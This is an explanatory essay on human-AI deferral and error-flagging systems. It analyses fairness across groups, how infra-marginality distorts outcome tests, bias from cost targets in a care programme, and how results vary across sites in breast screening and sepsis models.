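CoDoC, a medical deferral system that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, defers to clinicians at the AI scores where they have been more reliable than the AI. It learns these scores from past cases that include an AI score, a clinician's opinion and a confirmed diagnosis. On British breast screening data, it reduced false positives by 25 percent without missing more cancers. But the best rule for one group of clinicians may be wrong for another. Nobody seems to have published a test of CoDoC or a successor that reports AI and human accuracy on the deferred cases at each of several hospitals.

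### Some groups are deferred more often

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, studied models that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. They used records from the online learning platform Eedi, measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, and simulated passing the least certain 20 percent of predictions to a teacher. Accuracy was roughly 72 percent for all predictions and 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points higher for those not passed to the teacher.

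The error rate among deferred predictions was 1.45 to 1.60 times the rate among the kept ones. This implies the models would have got about 60 to 63 percent of the deferred predictions right, so deferring to teachers improves accuracy only if they do better than that. Mitton and colleagues didn't measure teachers' accuracy.

They did report how often the three models abstained for different groups of students:

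| Group | Share of predictions deferred |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| School Years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| School Years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |
| Weakest quarter of students | 16–17% |
| All four ability quarters | 16–23% |

Mitton and colleagues consider the gender and ability figures fair. They don't consider the gap between school years unfair either, because they think it most likely reflects the harder questions that older students get. This explanation is plausible, but their other results give it little support. Question difficulty explained at most 1.5 percent of the variation in a closely related measure of uncertainty. By another measure, the models were on average less uncertain about harder questions, because they could confidently predict that a student would fail.

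Neither result rules out the explanation. The models deferred predictions based on a third measure, the variance of the repeated predictions. A factor that explains little of the variation between individual predictions can also produce a modest gap between year groups. A direct test would compare abstention rates for younger and older students on equally difficult questions, but the study doesn't include one.

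Similar abstention rates don't prove that a system is fair. The rates for girls and boys were close, but the study doesn't report accuracy on the kept predictions by gender or school year, so one group could still have more uncaught errors. A low abstention rate isn't necessarily good for a group either. The weakest students had the fewest predictions deferred, which Mitton and colleagues count in the system's favor because it doesn't send struggling students to teachers by default. But more predictions about these students therefore go unchecked, and they warn that confident predictions of failure could have harmful consequences.

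A high abstention rate can disadvantage a group for reasons other than accuracy. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine how UK discrimination law would treat a lender whose model withholds uncertain predictions from loan officers. Groups with little credit history in the training data would tend to get uncertain predictions more often. Of two applicants equally likely to repay, one could then get a quick, AI-assisted decision while the other waits longer and depends more on a particular loan officer's judgment. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this could count as a disadvantage under the Equality Act 2010 even though the same uncertainty cut-off applies to everyone.

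They consider it legally safer to show the officer every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, but they don't claim this leads to better decisions. Their lending case is hypothetical, so it shows how harm could arise but doesn't measure how often it does.

Mitton and colleagues note that a separate cut-off for each group would equalise the rates. This would have a similar effect to local budgets. The system would also need data on each person's group, which it may not have.

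### Subgroup results at several coverages

PecMan is a deferral system for medical images that doesn't need a patient's group as an input when in use. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train a separate AI model for each patient group. Another model then decides whether to rely on one or more of these models, a clinician, or both.

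PecMan was tested on skin images, mammograms and two sets of chest X-rays, with the AI handling different shares of the cases alone. The results for skin images were also plotted separately for men and women. For both sexes, PecMan generally separated malignant from benign cases better than a version with a single model trained for fairness.

The main published scores are AUROCs averaged over all coverages. Here, AUROC measures how well the system separates diseased from healthy patients, rather than errors from correct cases. PecMan scored 97.6 percent on the skin images, or 97.2 percent after a penalty for differences between the sexes. On the mammograms it scored 92.9 percent, or 89.7 percent after a penalty for differences between patients aged 55 or under and older patients. The larger penalty shows that results still differed noticeably between the age groups, even though PecMan beat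 every rival on both scores.

Part of the age gap may come from how the clinicians in these tests were simulated. They were right on 92 percent of mammograms from the younger group and 98 percent from the older group. Their mistakes were random, so they did as well on hard images as on easy ones. Real reviewers may do much worse on images that are difficult for an AI, so this test can't identify hospitals where deferral would lower accuracy.

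Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the gap between groups. If the system always chose the better decision-maker for each case, the gap in error rates would equal the difference between the lowest error rates achievable for each group. Mistakes in choosing can add to that gap. Assigning cases better can't help a group much if neither the AI nor the clinicians do well on its cases.

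### Deferral can change how well people do

The accuracy formula is easy to misuse if you treat human accuracy as a fixed number. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that human accuracy can depend on which cases the system defers. They asked 226 people without special training to classify 150 galaxy images each as smooth or not smooth. All the images were cases that a deferral system had deferred to humans. One group saw equal numbers of each kind, another saw 90 percent smooth galaxies, and a third saw 10 percent smooth galaxies.

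People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 79 percent of smooth galaxies correctly when these were rare, 72 percent when the mix was even, and 62 percent when most galaxies were smooth. Overall accuracy was 75 percent with the even mix and 65 to 66 percent with the uneven mixes.

The statistical test for an overall effect of the mix was nevertheless far from significant (p = 0.735), while the effect on the difference between the two kinds of galaxy was very clear. These results are compatible because the test appears to average the two kinds equally, so that gains on the rare kind offset losses on the common kind. The raw percentages are pooled figures that count every image, and 90 percent of the images in an uneven mix are of the kind that people did worse on. The pooled figure is more relevant to an organisation that bears the consequences of the errors.

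If the AI would get 60 percent of the deferred cases right, as assumed earlier, deferring a fifth of all cases adds 3 points to overall accuracy when reviewers are 75 percent accurate on them, but only 1 point when reviewers are 65 percent accurate. A system could therefore lose most of its benefit at a site where nearly all the deferred cases are of one kind, even if the staff are just as skilled.

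Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven groups, people who changed their answer after a longer streak were more likely to be wrong. This analysis was exploratory. Participants got no feedback and weren't told what mix to expect, and experienced professionals might adapt to an uneven mix.

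Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found a different problem, in which people miss things they rarely see. The direction of the effect at a real site is therefore hard to predict from the galaxy study alone.

Deferral systems do send humans uneven mixes of cases. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, using training images of which 3.2 percent showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10 percent of all cases, they deferred 38 to 48 percent of the collapsed lungs. If collapsed lungs were equally rare in the test images, they would still have made up only about 12 to 15 percent of the deferred cases. A radiologist would mostly see images without one, which is closer to the conditions in which airport screeners miss rare objects.

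The researchers removed most training examples of one class from galaxy data. In that data, the class's share of deferred cases rose from about half to about 90 percent with two of the methods and to 67 percent with the third.

How a system presents a deferred case can also matter. Pesenti and colleagues cite an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which seeing the model's prediction influenced people's own answers. This is a risk for the warnings that Sargeant and colleagues prefer, because the loan officer would also see the uncertain prediction. However, Hemmer and colleagues found that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases an AI had deferred than on randomly chosen ones.

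Pesenti and colleagues propose telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be mostly of one kind. A site that wants to know whether deferral helps should test its reviewers on the mix of cases the system would send them and compare their answers with those the AI would have given.

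## Does a lower yield in one group mean that the system serves it worse?

A lower yield in one group does not necessarily mean that the system serves it worse. The yield can be lower because fewer of the group's cases are wrong, because the flagger ranks its cases less well, or because a lower cut-off applies to its cases. The table shows each cause separately, assuming as before that the scores of errors and of correct cases follow bell curves of the same width. The cut-off is the actual probability of error at which a case gets flagged.

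| Group | Base error rate | AUROC | Cut-off | Share flagged | Yield | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 20% | 0.80 | 30% | 23% | 49% | 56% |
| Fewer errors | 5% | 0.80 | 30% | 1.5% | 41% | 12% |
| Poorer ranking | 20% | 0.70 | 30% | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Lower cut-off | 20% | 0.80 | 15% | 47% | 35% | 81% |

The group with the lowest yield has the highest capture, so it is the best served of the four if reviews correct underpaid benefits. But if reviews delay payments or involve an inspector's visit, this group faces the most unnecessary disruption, because it gets many reviews and 65 percent of them find nothing.

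A group can end up with a lower cut-off without anyone choosing it. If the scores overstate that group's risk, a nominal cut-off of 30 percent might flag cases with a true risk of 15 percent. Local budgets also produce different cut-offs, because the last case that fits into the budget is riskier at some sites than at others.

According to *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, a model will generally perform unequally across groups that have different distributions of risk, even if it predicts as well as possible for every group and no matter how much data it has.

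### The average flag and the last one

Suppose a flagger sends a case to review whenever its probability of error is at least 30 percent. Group A has 100 flags, each with a 35 percent probability of being an error. Group B has 50 flags at 35 percent and 50 at 85 percent. The expected yields are 35 percent in A and 60 percent in B, so a manager might want to move some reviews from A to B.

Moving reviews to B would find fewer errors. Reviewers already check every case in B with a risk of 30 percent or more, so each review moved there would replace a 35 percent chance of finding an error with a chance below 30 percent. B's higher yield comes from 50 near-certain errors that reviewers would find anyway.

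A group's yield is an average over all its flagged cases, most of which are well above the threshold for flagging. But the value of moving a review from one group to another depends on the cases near the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions about different groups succeed. If police searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simple example where the test fails. In it, white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent. Searches succeed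 75 percent of the time for white drivers and 50 percent for Black drivers, even though officers apply the same standard to both groups.

Simoiu and colleagues then analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. They used a statistical model to estimate the probability of contraband at which officers began to search each group:

| Drivers | Searches that found contraband | Estimated cut-off |
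|---|---|---|
| White | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 26% | 13% |

Success rates for Black and white drivers were close, but the estimated cut-off for Black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. In the city of Raleigh, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often than searches of white drivers (16 percent against 13), even though the estimated cut-off for Black drivers was lower (6 percent against 9). One likely reason is that officers could more often see suspected contraband when they stopped Black drivers, which gave them some easy finds.

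These cut-offs are estimates, since officers don't write down a probability before a search. The model requires an assumption about the shape of the risk distribution in each group. Gaebler and Goel (2024) object in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* that the results of such models are sensitive to that assumption.

### Looking for a different cut-off

Gaebler and Goel's test uses only each group's flag rate and yield. If one group has a higher flag rate and a lower yield than another, the test indicates that its cut-off is lower. In the table at the start of this section, the group with the lower cut-off meets both conditions compared with the first group. The other two groups have lower yields than the first group but also lower flag rates, so the test is correctly inconclusive for them.

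The proof requires that, as risk increases, one group's share of the cases at each level of risk either never falls or never rises. One group is then riskier throughout. With equal cut-offs, its flag rate and yield would both be at least as high as the other group's, so neither group could have both a higher flag rate and a lower yield.

The condition can fail when cases in one group are much easier to judge than in the other. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations in which officers search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and the searches succeed 39 percent of the time for red drivers and 44 percent for blue. The cut-off for red drivers is 30 percent in both situations, but the cut-off for blue drivers is 35 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second. Anyone who saw only the search and success rates would conclude in both cases that red drivers faced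 the lower cut-off, which is true only in the first.

Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on loans, law students, defendants and police stops, although they had to estimate the risks from incomplete records. In simulations based on these data, the test was nearly always right when it was conclusive. They also applied it to 2.8 million stops by 56 California law enforcement agencies in 2022. It indicated a lower standard of evidence for searching Black people at 33 agencies and Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the rest.

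An organisation with an error flagger has the scores, so it can check more directly by comparing what share of the flagged cases just above the cut-off prove to be errors in each group. In the example with groups A and B, the share is 35 percent in both. If it were 20 percent in one group and 40 percent in the other, moving reviews to the second group would probably find more errors.

### Most errors found, or equal capture?

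When groups share a review budget, reviewers find the most errors by taking the riskiest cases regardless of group. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) defines one version of fairness as applying a single threshold on true risk to every group. But reviewers who follow this rule can miss a much larger share of errors in one group than in another.

Suppose group A also has 450 unflagged cases with a 10 percent risk, which brings its expected number of errors to 80. Group B has 500 unflagged cases with a 5 percent risk, so it has 85 errors. Here are three ways to use the 200 reviews, always taking the riskiest cases within each group:

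| Aim | Reviews, A and B | Errors found, A and B | Total found | Capture, A and B | Yield, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors | 100 and 100 | 35 and 60 | 95 | 44% and 71% | 35% and 60% |
| Equal capture | 150 and 50 | 40 and 42.5 | 82.5 | 50% and 50% | 27% and 85% |
| Equal yield | 17 and 183 | 6 and 64 | 70 | 7% and 75% | 35% and 35% |

Moving 50 reviews from B to A equalizes capture but reduces the total number of errors found by 12.5, because reviewers find 17.5 fewer errors in B and only 5 more in A. It also widens the gap in yield from 25 percentage points to 58.

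Equalising the yields would be much worse. The yield in A can't rise above 35 percent, so the agency would have to lower B's yield by reviewing cases there that are almost certainly correct. Group A, whose low yield seemed to be the problem, would lose 83 of its 100 reviews.

The argument for finding the most errors is that each error affects somebody, whichever group they belong to. Under equal capture, a person in B with a 35 percent chance of a wrong decision goes unreviewed so that a person in A with a 10 percent chance can be reviewed. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the most common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern whether everyone faces the same standard at this margin.

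The argument for equal capture is that people in A are harmed when the flagger can't pick out the errors that affect them. Those errors may do as much damage as errors in B, or more if people in A have less money to fall back on. Low capture may also reflect past decisions about what data to collect. An agency that puts more weight on errors in A should say how much more, because the weight determines how many errors in B it is willing to leave unreviewed.

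The trade-off can be small in practice. *Case Study* (2020) describes a project in Los Angeles that selects 150 people for social services intended to keep them from reoffending. Choosing the 150 with the highest risk gave a precision of 72.7 percent. Balancing recall across groups lowered it to 70.7 percent, a difference of about three people. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) likewise found that simple score adjustments greatly reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy in the settings it examined. The loss is small when each group has many cases with similar risks near the cut-off. It is larger in the example because A's next cases have a risk of only 10 percent.

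The Los Angeles project also considered adding people from under-represented groups instead of taking places from others. In the example, raising A's capture to 71 percent without cutting any of B's reviews would take about 215 extra reviews, which more than doubles the budget.

Reviews can also differ in cost, and errors can differ in size. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS, the US tax agency, conducts some audits cheaply by mail, including most of those that involve a tax credit for low-income workers. Budget cuts reduced the overall audit rate from 1 percent of returns in 2010 to 0.5 percent in 2016, and the rate fell most for people earning $1 million to $5 million. An agency that counts errors per review could divide its audits between rich and poor very differently from one that counts dollars recovered per hour of work.

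### When reviewers miss more errors in one group

So far, an error has counted as an error whenever a reviewer looked at it. Real reviewers miss some and wrongly "find" others:

measured yield = true yield × share of errors recognised + (1 − true yield) × share of correct cases called wrong

Suppose 40 percent of the flagged cases in each of two groups are errors, and reviewers never mark a correct case as an error. If reviewers recognise 90 percent of the errors in one group and 60 percent in the other, the measured yields are 36 and 24 percent. The flagger works equally well for both groups, so the gap comes entirely from the reviewers.

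Chicago uses a model to find restaurants with critical food safety violations sooner. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) reports that some clusters of inspectors found violations much more often than others. Those inspectors may have been stricter or may have visited riskier restaurants, and it can be hard to tell which. The model used the previous inspector's cluster as a predictor. If that inspector belonged to the cluster labelled purple, the modelled odds of a critical violation were 4.7 times as high, even if the previous visit had found nothing serious.

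*Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021) compared inspections of the same restaurants by different clusters of inspectors. Purple inspectors often found a violation where brown inspectors had just found none, while the opposite was much less common. The pattern held whichever cluster came first, so at least part of the difference was probably due to strictness. A restaurant's place in the queue therefore depended partly on who had last inspected it.

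Checking the cases just above the cut-off can't detect this kind of problem if the check uses the same reviewers' verdicts. Gaebler and Goel's test has the same weakness. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) reviewed 62 fairness metrics and found that 47 depend on comparing predictions with recorded outcomes. They consider such metrics justified only if one accepts the recorded outcomes as fair. An agency could test its own labels by having the same experienced reviewers recheck a random sample from every group without telling them the earlier verdicts. The recheck wouldn't reveal errors that leave no trace in the file.

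### A care programme that predicted costs

Groups can also look equal when they aren't. A well-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its extra-care programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. The algorithm was supposed to predict health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs.

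The model treated Black and white patients about equally when measured by cost. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure than white patients with the same score. They cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, partly because they had less access to care. The model therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were, even though it predicted costs accurately.

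Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthiest white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Each selected the top 3 percent of patients:

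| Target | Share of all costs in the selected group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled Black patients' share of the places, and the programme found more illness with the same number of places. In the earlier example, helping group A meant finding fewer errors overall. Here there was no such trade-off, because the original target didn't measure what the programme was for.

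Chronic conditions aren't a perfect measure of need either, because they come from medical records, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. But the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores by 84 percent.

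Human review had corrected very little of the bias. Doctors saw additional information about every patient above the 55th percentile and could consider them for the programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the programme had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

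## How much do results differ between real sites?

Results can differ several-fold between sites or hardly at all, depending on the system, what people do with its flags and which figure is compared. In a Swiss breast-screening programme, the same cut-off flagged 5 percent of the mammograms from one make of X-ray machine and 23.5 percent of those from another. A different system saved 41 to 44 percent of the reading work at each of three British centres.

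Most multi-site evidence comes from medicine, where the systems look for disease rather than wrong decisions. The measures carry over easily, with patients who have the disease taking the place of wrong decisions.

### Breast-screening systems in live use

ASSURE, a US study at five practices with 109 sites and 96 radiologists, covers far more sites than any other study described here. Its AI workflow sends mammograms with a possible missed cancer to a second review. The workflow included 208,891 scans, according to the ASCO Post's *Large AI Breast Cancer Screening Trial Increases Detection Rate*. RadNet, the imaging company that owns the AI developer DeepHealth, has praised the study's scale and diversity but has a commercial interest in the result.

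A higher detection rate across 109 sites could come from improvement at most of them or at only a few. It would be hard to tell which from each site's results, because 208,891 scans average only about 1,900 per site. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly the rate in the German study below, an average site would find about twelve cancers, and a 20 percent improvement would add two or three.

The German study, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a "safety net" that works much like an error flagger. A radiologist first reads the mammogram without help. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the AI score is above a fixed threshold, an alert marks the suspicious area and asks for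 a second look. Here is what happened to the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software:

| Stage | Women |
|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the radiologist had found nothing | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Recalled for further tests | 541 |
| Cancer confirmed | 204 |

About 9 percent of the alerts shown led to a cancer diagnosis, while doctors found cancer in 0.64 percent of all women in the group. The true yield may be higher, because radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and it will take two to three years of follow-up to learn how many of those women had cancer. Every mammogram also had another reader, who might have caught some of the 204 cancers that Eisemann and colleagues say would otherwise have been missed.

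In the main pooled result, AI support raised the detection rate by 17.6 percent, from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. The raw rates were much closer, at 6.0 without AI and 6.4 with it. Radiologists could choose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, and some used it mainly for mammograms it had already tagged as normal, so the AI group had fewer cancers to find.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this with a method that gives the most weight to teams of radiologists who read some mammograms with AI and some without. This is a sensible way to make a fair comparison, but it makes the 17.6 percent figure weaker evidence about teams that almost always or almost never used the software. One of the 12 sites contributed no women to the AI group.

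The improvement ranged from 12 to 23 percent across subgroups defined by age, breast density and whether it was the woman's first screening. The study didn't define any subgroups by site. There seems to be no reliable count of how often multi-site studies publish results for each site.

Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the system. Vara updated the software ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the pooled result averages over versions as well as sites.

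### A silent trial in London

The best evidence of how a threshold works when a system moves to a new place comes from a trial reported in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system alongside the usual readers at 12 sites in two National Health Service (NHS) screening services, without affecting patients. They set the system's thresholds with mammograms from 2016 and ran the trial in 2023.

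The system wanted to recall far more women than the human readers did. After about two weeks, the researchers used the new data to adjust the thresholds:

| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

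The AUROC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the older data and the trial, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that the AI would have sent two to three times as many women for further tests as the first reader. Adjusting the threshold brought the AI's rate fairly close to the human reader's at service 1 but left it at more than double the human rate at service 2.

Newer machines may be part of the reason. In the older data, the system recalled 6.3 percent of women screened on one Hologic model and 10.9 percent of those screened on Hologic's newer model. The mix of women also changed from week to week, for the human readers as well as the AI, which makes it hard to tell quickly whether a threshold is wrong. With only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, the trial was too small to compare how many cancers the system caught at each service, let alone at each of the 12 sites.

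### One cut-off for three machines

Retrospective tests run a system on old cases with known outcomes. They can include many more cancers than a short trial, but they can't show how people would have responded to the flags.

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system from iCAD on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (the same as capture) and specificity (the share of healthy women it leaves unflagged), once for all machines together and once for each machine. The yields in the table are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

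| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 35 | 21 | 130 |
| **Same cut-off for all** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Share flagged | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
| Capture | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
| Yield | 2.4% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| **Separate cut-offs** | 37 | 16 | 30 | |
| Share flagged | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
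| Capture | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% | 85.4% |
| Yield | 4.3% | 5.6% | 2.2% | 3.9% |

The system used the same cut-off on all three machines. Its yield was by far the highest on the Philips machine, but it also missed a third of the cancers there. A screening manager who compared only yields would have thought the system worked best on that machine. The pooled capture of 83.8 percent doesn't describe any of the three machines.

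The system gave mammograms from the Philips machine much lower scores, with a median of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Among mammograms with cancers found at screening, the median was 28 on the Philips machine and about 75 on the other two. The gap remained after Blum and colleagues adjusted for breast density, age and other differences between the women. According to an iCAD executive, a likely reason is that the system was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

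Separate cut-offs alone reduced the number of flags from about 4,220 to 2,880 and raised the number of cancers caught from 109 to 111. On the Philips machine, however, the system still missed 8 of 35 cancers, while the programme's radiologists had missed 2. Blum and colleagues conclude that some machines may need their own cut-offs and that it may be better not to use the AI on others.

The separate cut-offs probably look slightly better than they are, because the researchers chose and tested them on the same mammograms. Each site also used only one machine at a time, so some of the difference between machines could be a difference between sites. The comparison leaves out a seventh site because its machine didn't work with the software until September 2023. Until then, a screening programme that bought the system because of the pooled result would have got no flags at that site.

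In this test the AI alone decided which women to recall, which wouldn't be legal or ethical with real patients. In practice radiologists would review the flags, so too many flags would mostly mean extra work for them. But they could not make up for the missing flags on the Philips machine unless they also read the unflagged mammograms.

### British centres that differed less

Differences between sites can be much smaller when a person checks every disagreement with the AI. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (Oberije, Currie and colleagues, 2025) reports on the ARIES study, which tested a DeepHealth system on 306,839 mammograms from three British centres. Several authors work for DeepHealth or for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which took part in the study.

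British screening normally uses two human readers. In one workflow the study simulated, the AI replaces the second reader if it agrees with the first, and otherwise a second person reads the mammogram. The researchers fixed the software version and its thresholds before the analysis.

| | North London | North and East Devon | Gateshead | Published overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 189,257 | 65,839 | 51,743 | 306,839 |
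| Cancers found per 1,000, two human readers | 8.9 | 8.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 |
| Change with AI | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Women recalled, two human readers | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 4.4% |
| Change with AI, percentage points | −0.48 | −0.34 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Reading work saved | 41.0% | 42.9% | 43.7% | 42.5% |

The saving in reading work was nearly the same at all three centres, and the loss of detected cancers was small at each. But the reduction in recalls was twelve times as large in North London as in Gateshead. Over five years, that is about 900 fewer recalls in North London and about 20 fewer in Gateshead, where human readers already recalled far fewer women. A service that wants the AI mainly to spare women unnecessary tests would have gained almost nothing in Gateshead.

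The overall figures are simple averages of the three centres, so Gateshead counts as much as North London, which had 62 percent of the mammograms. If every mammogram counted equally, the two-reader detection rate would be about 8.5 per 1,000 instead of 8.1, and recalls would fall by about 0.38 points instead of 0.28. Oberije and colleagues state their method clearly, but a reader who mistook the overall figure for a pooled one would underestimate the effect on the total number of recalls.

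The AI workflow also passed the study's safety tests for each age group, breast density group and ethnic group. These tests allowed the workflow to find up to 5 percent fewer cancers than two human readers. Ethnicity data came only from North London, so the study can't show whether results for ethnic groups vary between centres.

The design makes large differences in detection unlikely. A cancer drops out of the count only if the original double reading caught it and both the AI and the first reader miss it. The AI also can't get credit for a cancer that the original readers failed to recall, since nobody did the further tests at the time. To estimate what the AI might add, Oberije and colleagues looked at cancers that came to light between screenings. Used alone, the AI flagged 41.2 percent of these women's earlier mammograms, and between 33.3 and 46.8 percent across centres and subgroups.

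Google's system also did well in a retrospective test on 115,973 mammograms from five NHS services. It would have found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, against 7.54 for the first human reader, and Kelly and colleagues report that this performance held up at all five services. However, the researchers set the system's threshold separately for each service, as Xi and Golden (2026) explain in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. The result is therefore evidence that the system can work at different services after calibration. The London trial shows what can happen when the calibration is out of date.

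The same test shows how a site's mix of women can change the result. Among women at their first screening, who have no earlier images for comparison and made up 14 percent of the total, the AI recalled 7.1 percent and the first human reader 11.8 percent. The AI recalled more women overall (6.5 against 5.5 percent), so it must have recalled about 6.4 percent of returning women, compared with about 4.5 percent for the human reader. If those rates held elsewhere, the AI would recall fewer women than the first reader only where first screenings made up more than about 29 percent of the total. They made up 17 percent in the German study and 21 percent in the Swiss one.

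Local arbitration rules also affect results. Some British services send a mammogram to an arbitration panel only when the two readers disagree, while others do so whenever either reader wants a recall. Before AI was introduced, the three services with the narrower rule sent 2.7 to 3.9 percent of mammograms to arbitration, and the two with the broader rule sent 5.6 and 12.1 percent. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing a human reader with the AI, the number of arbitration readings rose by 60 percent. Some services would handle the extra work more easily than others.

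Panels can also reject a system's correct flags. Google's researchers asked 22 mammogram readers to arbitrate past cases from two services, with the AI replacing the second reader. The workflow did about as well as the original double reading at both services, but the panels overruled the AI's correct recommendation to recall 93 women with cancer. According to Xi and Golden, most of these were hard-to-spot cancers that were detected only between screenings or at the next one.

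### Sepsis alerts

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most common tools for warning hospital staff when a patient is at risk of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested its second version on 227,091 hospital stays in four large US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the study found a low yield, many alerts and wide variation between institutions.

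The difference between an AUROC of 0.82 and one of 0.92 matters a great deal to a hospital that can respond to only a few alerts. Suppose 3.3 percent of patients develop sepsis, staff can check 5 percent of patients, and scores follow the bell curves used earlier. A system with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch about 33 percent of the sepsis cases, and one with an AUROC of 0.92 would catch about 56 percent. The study recommends that every institution test the model locally.

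Hospitals that follow this advice can still get figures that aren't comparable. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The model updates its prediction throughout a stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the yield 14.5 percent when each patient counted once, with the highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 and about 4 percent when every prediction counted separately.

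The choice of method changed the AUROC by 0.24, more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. The per-patient figure measures how well each patient's highest score separates those who will develop sepsis from those who won't. The per-prediction figure is closer to the situation of a nurse deciding whether to act on the score in front of her.

Results also depend on the definition of sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compared three definitions that a computer can apply to medical records, using 198,494 patient visits and a model trained on local data. The model's performance varied substantially between definitions and was best with Sepsis-3. Two hospitals with identical patients and software could therefore publish different yields if they used different definitions.

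Departments within a single hospital can also differ. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1 percent of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with 37.7 percent in intensive care. Part of this gap could reflect different numbers of patients, since weak links are harder to detect in small groups. But in particular services, some standard warning signs, such as the white blood cell count, did not separate patients with sepsis from those without it. Lactate was the only measurement with a consistent link in all nine services.

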